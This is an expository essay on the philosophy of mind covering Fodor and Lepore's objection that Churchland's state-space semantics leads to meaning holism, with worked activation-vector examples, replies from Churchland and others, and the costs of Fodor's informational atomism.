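# Conceptual holism in connectionist systems: Fodor and Lepore's objection and the replies

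## Neural networks, meaning and the two arguments at issue

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that explains abilities such as recognising faces or reading aloud using artificial neural networks, simplified models of the brain in which many small units pass activity to one another. Its rival, the classical theory, treats the mind as something like a digital computer that operates on the symbols of an inner language. Classicists hold that a thought, such as the thought that the cat is asleep, is a sentence in this inner language, whereas most connectionists hold that it is a pattern of activity across many units.

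A network's pattern of activity is a list of numbers, and nothing in the list itself makes it about cats. From 1986, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a pattern gets its meaning from its position among the network's other patterns. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, if he were right, no one could show that two minds share a concept. Fodor also argued separately, with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and later with the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, that such patterns lack the reusable parts that thinking requires. Readers often confuse the two objections. Distinguishing them takes some vocabulary from network modelling and the philosophy of language.

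### Units, weights and points in a space

A unit is the basic element of a network, the analogue of a neuron. At any moment it has an activation level, usually a number between 0 and 1. Connections join the units, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how a unit's activation is calculated. Each sender's influence is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the receiving unit. These influences are added up, and an activation function (a rule that, for example, turns negative sums into zero) converts the total into the receiving unit's activation. Input units take in information from outside the network, and output units deliver the answer. One or more hidden layers sit between them, made up of units that have no direct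 contact with the outside.

An invented network has two input units, one for long-wavelength (reddish) light and one for short-wavelength (bluish) light, and three hidden units. Hidden unit A has a weight of 1 from the long-wave input and 0.5 from the short-wave input. The corresponding weights are 0.5 and −0.5 for B, and 0 and 1 for C. A red tile gives input levels of 0.8 and 0.2, so A receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, B receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and C receives 0.2. A blue tile gives input levels of 0.2 and 0.8, so B receives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which the activation function turns into 0.

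| Tile | Input (long, short) | Hidden units (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Blue | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Purplish red | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.85, 0.2, 0.3) |

Each entry in the last column is an activation vector, which lists the activity levels of a group of units at one moment. The vector corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per unit. With three hidden units, the point lies somewhere inside a cube. With three hundred, the space is impossible to draw, but the algebra is the same. The activation space consists of all the vectors the group can take.

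The usual measure of the distance between two points is Euclidean distance. To calculate it, we subtract the two vectors unit by unit, square the differences, add them and take the square root. The distance between the red and the blue tile is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.73, and the distance between the two reds is 0.15. So the hidden layer places the reds close together and the blue far from them. People call this arrangement of distances the geometry of a representation.

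In a working network, the weights are set by training rather than by hand. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, trained networks with three hidden units to sort colour samples into five categories, starting from random weights. They used backpropagation, a procedure that compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, for up to 10,000 rounds. They then computed the Euclidean distances between the resulting hidden vectors. Neuroscientists describe brains in the same terms. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a brain region as an axis and each pattern of activity as a point.

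### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own unit. This is called local representation, and the stock example is the "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires when you think of your grandmother. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the content, and each of those units also takes part in other representations. A well-known example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English. After training, it had no unit for vowels and none for consonants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it distinguished the two by characteristic patterns across all the hidden units.

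A single layer can represent some things locally and others in a distributed way. In an input layer with one unit for "has hooves", one for "swims" and one for "has fangs", each feature is represented locally, while the representation of a horse is distributed over the units. A high value on the hooves axis is easy to interpret, but the axes of a trained hidden layer usually are not, since each unit responds to many unrelated things. Fodor and Lepore (1999) put great weight on this contrast in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. A semantic dimension is an axis that stands for a property, such as hardness, along which one can rank concepts, while a neural dimension is an axis that stands for the activity of one unit or neuron, whatever that activity may mean.

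Distributed patterns attracted philosophers because they seem less arbitrary than words. The shape of a written word is no guide to its meaning; "cat" looks more like "cap" than like "kitten". But when the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained networks on simple sentences, the hidden-layer activation vectors for "boy" and "cat" lay closer to each other than to those for "ball" and "potato", and all four nouns lay apart from the verbs. If similarity between patterns tracks similarity between meanings, perhaps the geometry of the patterns fixes what they mean. Churchland's state-space semantics is a theory of this type.

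### Concepts, and the trouble with sharing them

Content is what a thought represents. If you believe that there is a glass of water in front of you, that is the content of your belief, and your neighbour can believe, doubt or hope for the same thing. The meaning of "concept" is less settled. The philosopher Edouard Machery defines a concept, as cognitive scientists use the term, as a body of information about something that is stored in long-term memory and that the mind uses by default. On this usage, your concept of a dog might include the information that dogs bark. Fodor uses the word for a component of thoughts, so the concept DOG is what the belief that dogs bark and the fear that the dog will bite have in common. The choice matters because, if a concept is a body of information, people who know different things about dogs may have different concepts of a dog.

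Meaning holism is the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts or concepts depends on the content of all the others. In Laakso and Cottrell's illustration, what I mean in thinking "that's a dog" depends on what I mean in thinking "that's a lightbulb". This view can arise from supposing that a word's meaning consists in the inferences people draw with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives an example in which "squirrel" is connected with "animal", "animal" with "koala", and "koala" with "Australia", so a change in what someone means by "Australia" also changes what they mean by "squirrel".

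The obvious way to stop the chain early is to count only some beliefs as part of a word's meaning. "Squirrels are animals" would be part of the meaning of "squirrel", while "there is a squirrel in my garden" would be what philosophers call collateral information, something I only happen to believe. Drawing this line in a principled way requires the disputed distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is ("bachelors eat out a lot"). W. V. O. Quine attacked that distinction in 1951, arguing that we test statements against experience together, as parts of a whole theory, rather than one at a time.

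Together, these points give a short argument for holism. Some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning, and nothing principled separates those from the rest, so all of them are. Anyone who accepts this and rejects the analytic/synthetic distinction will struggle to say when two people share a concept. If you believe that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants and I have never thought about it, we mean different things by "elephant", because every inference counts, and therefore different things by every other word. We cannot disagree about the elephants, because there is no single claim that you accept and I reject. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, regards the damage to psychology as the chief problem, because a generalisation about what people do when they believe there is water in front of them requires more than one person to have that belief.

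A holist can say that you and I mean nearly the same thing by "elephant" because we share most of our beliefs about elephants. But to count a belief as shared, one must already have matched the concepts in it. You and I both think that elephants are mammals only if we mean the same thing by "mammal", which holism denies. Requiring agreement on only some beliefs does not help either. Fodor and Lepore ask what, other than the analytic/synthetic distinction, would keep that requirement from extending to all beliefs. A measure of distance between activation vectors seems to offer the missing account of similarity, since one can compute distances without first deciding who believes what.

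Each step towards holism is open to dispute. Quine's verdict is less widely accepted than it once was, and several philosophers have defended workable versions of the distinction he attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism also points out a gap in the reasoning. Even if everything a person believes helps to determine what "elephant" means, a different set of beliefs might determine the same meaning, just as different sums can have the same total. Full holism needs the further assumption that every difference in beliefs changes the meaning.

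Fodor himself responds by denying the opening premise. According to his informational atomism, a concept gets its content from a causal or lawful link to what it stands for. DOG is about dogs because dogs reliably trigger it, whatever else the thinker believes. This view still has difficulty explaining error. A fox at dusk also triggers DOG, and atomists have not agreed on why DOG does not therefore mean "dog or fox at dusk".

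### Parts and combinations

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts of a complex representation, together with how they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. "Brown" makes the same contribution to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", which is why someone who knows the three words understands both phrases without having seen either before. A constituent is a part that has its own meaning and recurs in other complex representations.

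Productivity is the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences or thoughts from a limited stock of words or concepts. English speakers, for example, can join any two statements with "and", join the result to a third, and continue until they run out of breath or memory. Systematicity is the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think structurally related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who relies on a phrase book may lack this ability in the foreign language. She may have memorised how to say "the angry jay chased the cat" without knowing how to say "the angry cat chased the jay".

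### Two arguments that need separating

Fodor and Lepore's argument, from 1992 onwards, is about what fixes the meaning of a representation and whether two minds can share that meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn published a different argument in 1988, which Fodor and McLaughlin renewed in 1990, about whether the representations have constituents. These critics hold that without constituents, the systematicity of thought would be an accident.

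A network can have either problem without the other, so a good reply to one argument does not answer the other. A network might store separate patterns for JOHN, LOVES and MARY and slot them into place like words in a sentence. It would then have all the parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but if the JOHN pattern means John only because of its position among the other patterns, Fodor and Lepore's objection still applies in full. In another network, every pattern might get its content through a causal link to the world, while the pattern for "John loves Mary" has no part that stands for John. That network avoids holism but still faces the question about systematicity.

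The two arguments are probably easy to confuse because both involve compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn use it to explain an ability, arguing that people think systematically because their thoughts have parts with stable meanings. Fodor and Lepore treat it as a test that any theory of meaning has to pass, and they doubt that holistic theories can pass it. Their example is "pet fish". One may infer from "it's a pet fish" that it weighs less than three ounces, but not from "it's a pet" or "it's a fish" alone. If meanings were bundles of inferences, the meaning of the phrase would contain something that its parts do not supply. Block replies that a holist may count "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" among the inferences that belong to "pet", and that excluding it assumes that holism is false. The example therefore has little force against someone who is already a holist.

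The dispute over meaning lasted about seventeen years. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) recounts that Churchland had come across the idea that brain functions occupy many-dimensional spaces in a 1979 paper on the cerebellum by Andras Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás. The latest contribution in the table is by the philosopher Calvo Garzón.

| Year | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Churchland's "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology", in *Mind* |
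| 1992 | Fodor and Lepore's objection, in chapter 6 of *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* |
| 1993 | Churchland's response and their reply, in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* |
| 1996 | A further exchange, in *The Churchlands and Their Critics* |
| 1998 | Laakso and Cottrell's conference paper on comparing networks; Churchland's "Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity", which relies on their work |
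| 1999 | Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder |
| 2000 | Laakso and Cottrell's journal article, "Content and Cluster Analysis" |
| 2003 | Calvo Garzón's complaint that Churchland still has no answer to the problem of collateral information |

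## Fodor and Lepore: why similarity of position cannot replace sameness of meaning

We can compute the distance between the points that represent two people's concepts without knowing what either person believes, but only if the points lie in the same space. Fodor and Lepore object to Churchland that your concepts and mine are in different heads, so we need to know what would make your space and mine the same before we can call your concept of a dog close to mine.

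### The argument from dimensions

One of Churchland's illustrations is a space in which each point is a face and each axis stands for a property by which people tell faces apart, such as the width of the nose. He draws three axes but thinks that the human version probably has at least twenty. If we choose the axes well, people will judge faces that lie close together to look alike. Fodor and Lepore point out that this depends on the choice of axes, because distance measures similarity only in the respects that the axes stand for. If the weight of the face's owner replaced nose width, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike.

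They built their objection on this point in chapter 6 of *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) and restated it in 1999. It has five steps:

1. According to state-space semantics, two people's concepts are similar in content if they occupy similar positions in a space.
2. We can compare the positions only if they lie in the same space, or in two spaces with the same axes.
3. Two spaces have the same axes only if the axes stand for the same properties.
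4. To say that an axis of your space and an axis of mine stand for the same property is to say that they have the same meaning.
5. So we cannot establish that two concepts are similar in meaning until we have established that some other representations are the same in meaning, and the appeal to similarity was supposed to make sameness of meaning unnecessary.

Suppose DOG has the position (0.8, 0.3) in your space and in mine. If the first axis stands for size and the second for tameness in both spaces, we agree about dogs. But if your axes stand for hardness and price, the matching numbers are no evidence that we agree.

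Churchland could try to weaken step 4 by requiring only that the axes be similar in meaning. But on his theory, similarity of meaning is similarity of position, so the axes would need positions in some further space, and the same question would arise about that space's axes. He could also reject step 2 and compare positions in spaces with different axes, as he did in 1998 using Laakso and Cottrell's measure.

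The five steps do not lead to holism on their own. If human conceptual space had six axes and everyone shared them, similarity would be well defined and small differences in position would not matter. The risk of holism arises because we have to say which of a person's beliefs supply axes. If they all do, two people have the same space only if they have views on all the same questions. If only some do, we need a principle for choosing them, and that principle looks very much like the analytic/synthetic distinction.

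### What holism would cost

Fodor and Lepore argue that Churchland's theory leads to holism and that holism is intolerable, so the strength of their objection depends largely on how bad holism is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents holism's problem with communication as a dilemma. If you and I share every belief, we understand each other but have no news to exchange. If we differ on anything, we mean different things by all our words, and I do not understand what you tell me. Holism also makes language learning hard to explain, because a child could not understand any part of English until she had mastered all of it. A holist might reply that the child speaks a series of private languages, each complete in itself. But then she never speaks the same language as her parents, and the problem of communication returns. Reasoning is affected too, because when someone draws a conclusion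 that she did not believe before, the new belief changes what her words mean. They no longer mean what they meant in the premises, so the inference is invalid.

Fodor shared Block's worry about psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, the laws of belief and desire that he hoped for would require the same content in different people and in one person at different times. He thought it obvious that people with very odd beliefs could still share our concepts. Bishop Berkeley believed that chairs are mental, and Fodor asked which concept Berkeley was supposed to lack, MENTAL or CHAIR.

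Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, replied that holism has these problems in principle but avoids them in practice. A holist still has to explain how people manage to talk to one another. Saying that they mean nearly the same things requires the measure of nearness that Fodor and Lepore say is missing. Another explanation is that context limits which beliefs matter. If you offer me sugar for my coffee, only a few beliefs about sugar matter, such as that it is sweet, and we probably share them. This works less well for disagreements, because the disputed belief matters to the conversation and the two parties do not share it.

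### Three questions about dimensions

Fodor and Lepore (1999) ask three questions about the dimensions of Churchland's space and regard each as an old problem about meaning in new notation.

Fodor and Lepore ask what constrains the choice of dimensions. We could classify faces by the noses they contain, or noses by the faces that contain them. We could locate APPLE in a space of colours or RED in a space of fruits. Dimensions differ from the features used in older theories of meaning only in allowing degrees, and those theories had the same problem. They had to say why "mother" should be defined in terms of "parent" and not the other way round.

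Treating every candidate as a dimension does not help. Positions in the space show how concepts relate to the dimensions, but not how the dimensions relate to one another in meaning. The more dimensions a theorist posits, the less the theory explains. In the extreme case, every concept has its own dimension, and we learn only that DOG means dog.

Fodor and Lepore suspect that this doesn't trouble Churchland because deep down he thinks only sensory properties can be dimensions. That would settle which dimensions to use, and since human beings have much the same senses, it might also give us a common space. They call the resulting empiricism deeply implausible, and it is hard to see how we could locate JUSTICE or PRIME NUMBER by how things look, sound and feel.

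Fodor and Lepore also ask where the dimensions get their content. Placing DOG high on an axis for tameness in effect makes the inference from "it's a dog" to "it's tame" part of what DOG means. TAME cannot then get its content from its relation to DOG, because the explanation would be circular. Churchland's answer, as they understand it, is that the dimensions get their content from causal relations to the world, so an axis stands for redness because red things affect it. Fodor and Lepore do not object to this, but they ask why DOG could not get its content the same way. If it could, Churchland would no longer need positions in a space to explain what DOG means.

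Churchland can give some reason for treating the two differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theories suit words like "red" and "cat", which we can apply to something in front of us, much better than they suit words like "unless", "quickly" or "big". He might therefore use causal relations for concepts close to perception and positions for the rest. But anyone who holds a two-part theory has to explain what keeps the parts together. In 1992, Fodor and Lepore asked such theorists why a concept could not have the same inferential role as WATER and yet refer to the number four.

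Their remaining question is how to compare concepts that people rank on different dimensions. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis for proximity to Guadalajara that mine lacks. If our concepts of Nebraska agree in every other respect, how similar are they?

This is the problem of collateral information. Your belief about Guadalajara seems to have nothing to do with what you mean by "Nebraska", but state-space semantics has no rule for leaving it out, and geometry alone cannot supply one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we both place NEBRASKA at (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) on axes for flatness, size and cold winters, and that you also place it at 0.2 on the Guadalajara axis. To calculate the Euclidean distance, we have to subtract my vector from yours axis by axis, but I have no fourth number.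 We could fill this gap in several ways.

| What we do about my missing number | Distance between our concepts | What we assume by doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the axis | 0 | Your belief about Guadalajara is no part of your concept |
| Enter 0 | 0.2 | I think Nebraska is as far from Guadalajara as anywhere could be |
| Enter 0.5 | 0.3 | I think the distance is middling |

Ignoring the axis, though the natural choice, requires deciding that the belief is merely collateral, and measuring distances was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. A general rule of ignoring every axis that two people do not share would make their concepts identical whenever they agreed on the few questions they had both considered, however bizarre their other beliefs were.

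People can also share dimensions but give them different weights. You and I may both consider how well read philosophers and engineers are, but I think it matters for philosophers and not for engineers, while you think the reverse. We can weight the distance formula by multiplying each squared difference by a number before adding, but the formula does not determine whose weights to use.

The NEBRASKA example assumes that each belief adds an axis to the space. This is a reasonable reading of a theory whose axes stand for properties, but a trained network has a fixed number of units, and learning about Guadalajara does not add one. Fodor and Lepore reply that a space whose axes are neurons is not a space of meanings. Even if we set that reply aside, the problem of collateral information remains. When a network learns something new about Nebraska, its weights change and its NEBRASKA vector may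 move. If position fixes meaning, Churchland needs some way to distinguish movements that change the concept from movements that only reflect a new fact.

### Four jobs for a theory of meaning

Fodor and Lepore argue that even if Churchland could answer all three questions and give us a sound measure of similarity, we would have little use for it. People have wanted a theory of meaning to state the conditions under which sentences are true, to explain how the meanings of complex expressions depend on their parts, to say what good translations preserve, and to support explanations of people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. Fodor and Lepore think a theory based on similarity would probably fail at all four.

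Fodor and Lepore's example for truth conditions is "Nixon is dead". An ordinary theory assigns the man Nixon to the name and the property of being dead to the predicate, so the sentence is true if and only if Nixon is dead. They guess that a similarity theorist would instead assign to the predicate a range of properties that resemble being dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed resembles being dead, but a comatose Nixon is still alive. They also consider settling for rough truth, on which "Nixon is dead" would be roughly true if Nixon were similar to being dead. This fails too, because dogs are similar to cats, but it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats.

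A similarity theorist does not have to accept that guess. Churchland needs similarity to compare your concepts with mine, but he can still say that each of us has concepts with exact truth conditions. Suppose I count people as dead when their brains stop working and you count them as dead when their hearts stop. "Nixon is dead" then has a different exact truth condition for each of us, and the two differ only in unusual cases. When I report your belief in my words, I may be slightly wrong, but the sentence is not true on either meaning if Nixon is in a coma. Fodor and Lepore themselves observe that the similarity theories they know of either keep the ordinary notion of the set of things a word applies to or do not discuss it.

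Fodor and Lepore compare two schemas for composition, S2 and S3. S2, which applies when a word keeps its meaning from one phrase to another, says that whatever is part of an expression's meaning is also part of the meaning of any larger expression that contains it. S3 replaces identity with similarity. It says that whatever is similar to part of an expression's meaning is also similar to part of the meaning of any larger expression that contains it. They accept S2 and say that S3 is surely false. In their example, "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. The leopard sentence in turn partly resembles "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the explosion sentence is close in meaning to "cat".

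This example does not refute S3, because the leopard sentence is not a constituent of the explosion sentence. It shows only that A can resemble B in one respect and B can resemble C in another without A resembling C. S3 follows from S2. If "cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard", and the meaning of "leopard" is part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", then "cat" is similar in meaning to part of that sentence. So S3 can be false only if S2 is also false, which would require words to change their meanings when used in sentences.

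A better argument is that if a word's meaning were only similar each time it occurred, small changes could accumulate from phrase to phrase until little of the original meaning was left. Whether a connectionist has to accept this drift depends on the network. If a network uses the same vector for BROWN in BROWN DOG and in BROWN CAT, then BROWN has exactly the same position, and so the same content, in both phrases, however that content compares with your concept or mine. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about whether networks do reuse vectors this way.

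A language has infinitely many sentences, but a translation manual has to be finite, so it must pair basic words, such as "chat" and "cat", and give rules for translating everything built from them. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if similarity of meaning is lost when words are combined, no finite manual can preserve it.

Similarity of meaning may survive composition better than Fodor and Lepore suppose. If two speakers share a space and both combine meanings by adding vectors, the distance between their vectors for a phrase is never greater than the sum of the distances between their vectors for its parts. For example, if their BROWN vectors are 0.1 apart and their DOG vectors are 0.1 apart, their BROWN DOG vectors are at most 0.2 apart. Long sentences could drift further, and other methods of combination could magnify the differences. That would not disqualify the theory, since real translations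 also drift, particularly translations of translations. But the calculation assumes that the speakers share a space, and Fodor and Lepore question that assumption in their argument from dimensions.

Explanation by belief and desire is the most serious of the four. Under Fodor and Lepore's schema S4, roughly, if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and can do something about Q, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring Q about. The P she wants must be the same as the P in her belief. Imitation diamonds are very similar to diamonds, but someone can want diamonds without wanting imitations. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, and much of what minds are for is telling such things apart. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and whether the similarity matters depends on which respect.

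S4 requires sameness of content only within one thinker. If you want water and believe that turning on the tap will get you some, the desire and the belief have to share a concept. A network could meet this requirement by using the same WATER vector in both states. S4 will then apply to each of us if we each use one vector for both of our own states, whether or not my vector matches yours. The diamond example isn't a problem either, because a network can represent diamonds and imitation diamonds as two nearby points and respond to them quite differently.

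Sameness of meaning is harder to secure over time. Someone who decides at breakfast to buy milk and goes to the shop at noon has learnt things in between. If every new belief changes every concept, her concept of milk has changed by noon, and what she now believes the shop sells is not quite what she wanted at breakfast.

The further demand for sameness between thinkers arises because psychologists want generalisations that apply to more than one person. Similarity might be enough for this if the differences between people are small compared with the differences between neighbouring concepts within one person. If your DIAMOND is much closer to my DIAMOND than to my IMITATION DIAMOND, I should usually be able to predict what you will do in a jeweller's shop. I will sometimes be wrong, but generalisations about belief and desire have exceptions anyway, which is why S4 includes "other things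 being equal". So a psychologist could probably manage without exact sameness between thinkers, but would still need a reliable way of comparing them. The case against similarity as a basis for psychology therefore rests mostly on the argument from dimensions.

### Should the list of jobs change?

Fodor and Lepore do not expect any of this to persuade Churchland. They guess that he would call his proposal more radical than they realise, since he means to replace the traditional problems about meaning as well as the traditional notion of meaning. They call this offer "a pig in a poke" and reply that it would be foolish to give up on the main problems in return for a promise to solve new ones that nobody can yet list.

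That is a good answer to a bare promise, but a connectionist can name at least one new job. Distances in the face space are supposed to predict which faces people judge to be alike, and we can test whether they do. Fodor and Lepore say that psychologists had worked with semantic spaces long before Churchland, and that most of them eventually concluded that such spaces didn't answer any question. Even a connectionist who disputes that history still needs an account of truth, because predicting that people find two faces alike does not tell us what it would take for a belief about either of them to be true.

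There is also a practical argument for keeping the traditional list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jason Stanley argued in 2008 that theories tying the meaning of "dog" to the set of dogs have produced much more than holistic theories have. This comparison is now somewhat dated, because large language models have revived the idea that a word's meaning lies in how it is distributed among other words, which the encyclopedia counts as a route to holism. But Stanley was comparing accounts of how the meanings of sentences depend on their parts, and a model can handle language well without providing such an account.

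A more radical option is to deny that there are meanings at all. Fodor and Lepore remark that Churchland sometimes seems tempted by this, and they accept that someone who takes this option need not explain how similarity of meaning does the four jobs. But someone who claims that positions in a space are meanings cannot take it.

### Informational atomism and its costs

Fodor holds that having one concept never requires having any other, as Stainton and Viger (2000) explain in their review of his book *Concepts*. On his theory, you and I share the concept NEBRASKA if each of us has a mental symbol with the right causal or lawful link to Nebraska, whatever either of us believes about Guadalajara. Fodor (2004) says that the concepts you have depend on what you can think about, not on what you know.

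Knowledge still matters in practice, because dogs would not reliably trigger your DOG symbol if you did not know what they look like or that they bark. But on Fodor's view this knowledge only maintains the link between dogs and the symbol, much as a telescope can let an astronomer see a star without being part of what she thinks about it. Two people can maintain the same link through different beliefs.

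Fodor and Lepore deny that they presuppose atomism when they attack holism, though Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that they do at a crucial point. The five steps of the argument from dimensions do not depend on atomism, which matters more to the claim that holism is intolerable. If every rival theory has problems as serious as holism's, a holist can reasonably accept the problems of her own theory.

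One difficulty for atomism is explaining error, as when a fox at dusk triggers DOG. Fodor answers that foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do. If dogs did not trigger it, foxes would not either, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. He calls this asymmetric dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory, including this one, has convincingly kept errors out of the meanings of our words. Some critics argue that one has to consult a thinker's other beliefs to decide which uses of a concept are mistakes. If they are right, the atomist cannot explain error without giving up atomism.

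A different problem arises when two concepts stand for the same thing. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that one is beautiful and the other is not. If a concept's content is only its link to the thing it stands for, the two concepts have the same content. Fodor therefore distinguishes concepts partly by their vehicles, the mental symbols that carry the content. MORNING is a constituent of THE MORNING STAR but not of THE EVENING STAR. We then have to explain the person's behavior by her symbols rather than by the content of her beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Fodor regarded such cases as rare exceptions to the laws of psychology.

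Bilgrami doubts that symbols can do this, and uses an example from Saul Kripke. Someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician without realising that they are one man, so he has two concepts but only one name. Fodor can say that the man has two mental symbols, PADEREWSKI-1 and PADEREWSKI-2. But our only reason for saying so is that the man reasons as though there were two people. If his inferences determine how many symbols he has, the theory again depends on inferential role. Fodor could insist that the number of symbols is a fact about the brain, independent of how the man reasons. But Bilgrami argues that Fodor would then have to suppose that types of thought correspond exactly to types of brain state, which he had spent much of his career denying.

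If Bilgrami is right, Fodor faces a version of the problem that he and Lepore raised for Churchland. On Fodor's account, a concept consists of what it refers to together with a mental symbol. For you and me to share a concept in this full sense, our symbols must be of the same type. If inferential role helps to determine the type, Fodor has to say how much of our inferential roles must match, and he is no more entitled than Churchland to answer by separating the inferences that fix meaning from those that do not. He can still say that we both refer to Nebraska, which is more than Churchland's theory guarantees, but reference alone cannot distinguish the concept of the Morning Star from the concept of the Evening Star.

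Atomists also have to treat many concepts as simple even though they seem to have parts. BACHELOR, for example, seems to be made from UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE. Fodor and his colleagues tested this in the 1970s by comparing how easily people understand related sentences. If "bachelor" contains a hidden negation, a sentence about bachelors should be about as hard to understand as one about men who are "unmarried" or "not married". They found that the sentences with "bachelor" were easier. This is some evidence that people do not break the word into parts when they hear it, although several linguists have explained the result in other ways.

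If most concepts have no parts, it is hard to see how anyone learns them. On the usual account, we learn a concept by testing a hypothesis about what it applies to, for example that bachelors are unmarried men. We must already have the concepts in the hypothesis to form it. When a concept has no parts, the only suitable hypothesis contains the concept itself. A child would already need RED to test the idea that RED applies to red things. In 1975, Fodor concluded that the concepts expressed by single words are innate and that experience merely triggers them.

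Stainton and Viger ask why, if experience is only a trigger, people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from dill pickles. In 1998 Fodor proposed that to be a doorknob just is to be the kind of thing that minds like ours latch on to after experience with typical doorknobs. On this view, we may innately have a mechanism for acquiring the concept and not the concept itself. The drawback is that being a doorknob becomes partly a fact about human minds. Fodor also holds that typical examples are important to how we acquire a concept but are not part of its content.

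Werning (2002), in *How to Compose Contents*, argues that atomism fails a test that Fodor used against other theories. Fodor had argued that a concept cannot be an ability to recognise things, because someone may be good at recognising hair and red things but bad at recognising red hair. Werning applies the same reasoning to atomism's lawful links between symbols and things. Suppose a link is lawful only if the symbol and the thing occur together at least 90 per cent of the time. ROBOT and DOG might each meet this standard at 92 per cent, but if their failures are independent, the figure for ROBOT DOG will be only about 85 per cent, too low for a lawful link.

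Fodor could reply that only simple concepts need links of their own, and that ROBOT DOG gets its content from ROBOT and DOG. This seems a good reply, but his opponents can use it too. Someone who thinks that concepts are abilities to recognise things can require such abilities for RED and HAIR, and say that RED HAIR gets its content from them by the rules of combination. Churchland could likewise say that position fixes the meanings of simple concepts only, if his networks have some way of combining them.

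## Churchland's reply: concepts as positions in a network's own space

In 1998 Churchland answered the argument from dimensions by giving up the idea of shared axes. He proposed to locate a concept by its distances from the other concepts in the same network, so two networks' axes need not stand for the same properties. The proposal relies on an account of how networks learn that he had been developing since the 1980s.

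### How learning divides up the space

A network starts with random weights, so its hidden layer may at first place two similar reds far apart and a red next to a blue. Backpropagation moves these points by changing the weights. Inputs that require the same answer tend to end up near one another, since the output units can then respond to them in the same way. After training, the activation space has a region for each category the network can recognise. The activation vectors change with each input, but the weights retain what the network has learnt. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland (2007) takes the same view of brains, holding that the connections between neurons store everything the creature has learnt.

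Each region has a prototype at its centre, the average of the vectors that members of the category produce. If the only reds are the two from the invented colour network, at (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.85, 0.2, 0.3), the prototype for red is (0.875, 0.25, 0.25). Each red lies about 0.08 from it, and the blue tile about 0.66. Churchland holds that the distance between two prototypes reflects how alike the categories are, and that a point's distance from its category's prototype reflects how typical an example it is.

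He also had a working example, a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell and a colleague built in 1990. Townsend (2023) describes it in detail in *Representation in Neural Networks*. Its input was a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, with one unit for the brightness of each pixel. These 4,096 units fed into a hidden layer of 80, which fed into eight output units. Five of the output units gave a code that served as the person's name, two indicated male or female, and one indicated whether the picture showed a face. The training set had 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures of other things. The network learned all of these, and it correctly named the same eleven people in 98 per cent of new photographs. With strangers, it always detected a face and got the gender right about 80 per cent of the time.

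The points in the hidden layer's 80-dimensional space fell into nested regions. Faces were separate from everything else, and the face region was divided into male and female regions, each containing smaller regions for individual people. A point midway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender.

Churchland showed the pictures that would excite particular hidden units most strongly. Each was a pattern covering the whole face, and none of the 80 axes stood for the width of a nose. Fodor and Lepore had asked how the dimensions are to be chosen. The network's builders chose how many hidden units to use, but not which properties the units would represent, and it is hard to find any property that a single unit did represent.

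The builders first trained the network to reproduce each photograph after compressing it into 80 hidden units. They then attached the output units for names and genders and trained the connections leading to them. Townsend attributes the division between male and female faces to this explicit training on gender. But if the second stage left the earlier connections unchanged, as his description suggests, then resemblances among the photographs had already determined the positions of the points, and the labels determined only where the boundaries ran. That would suit Churchland, who wants the layout of the space to reflect the world and not just the experimenter's categories.

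### What the picture explains

Laakso and Cottrell list three psychological findings that state-space semantics explains. Different people largely agree on how similar two things are. In priming, people recognise a word faster when it comes just after a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, so a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin does.

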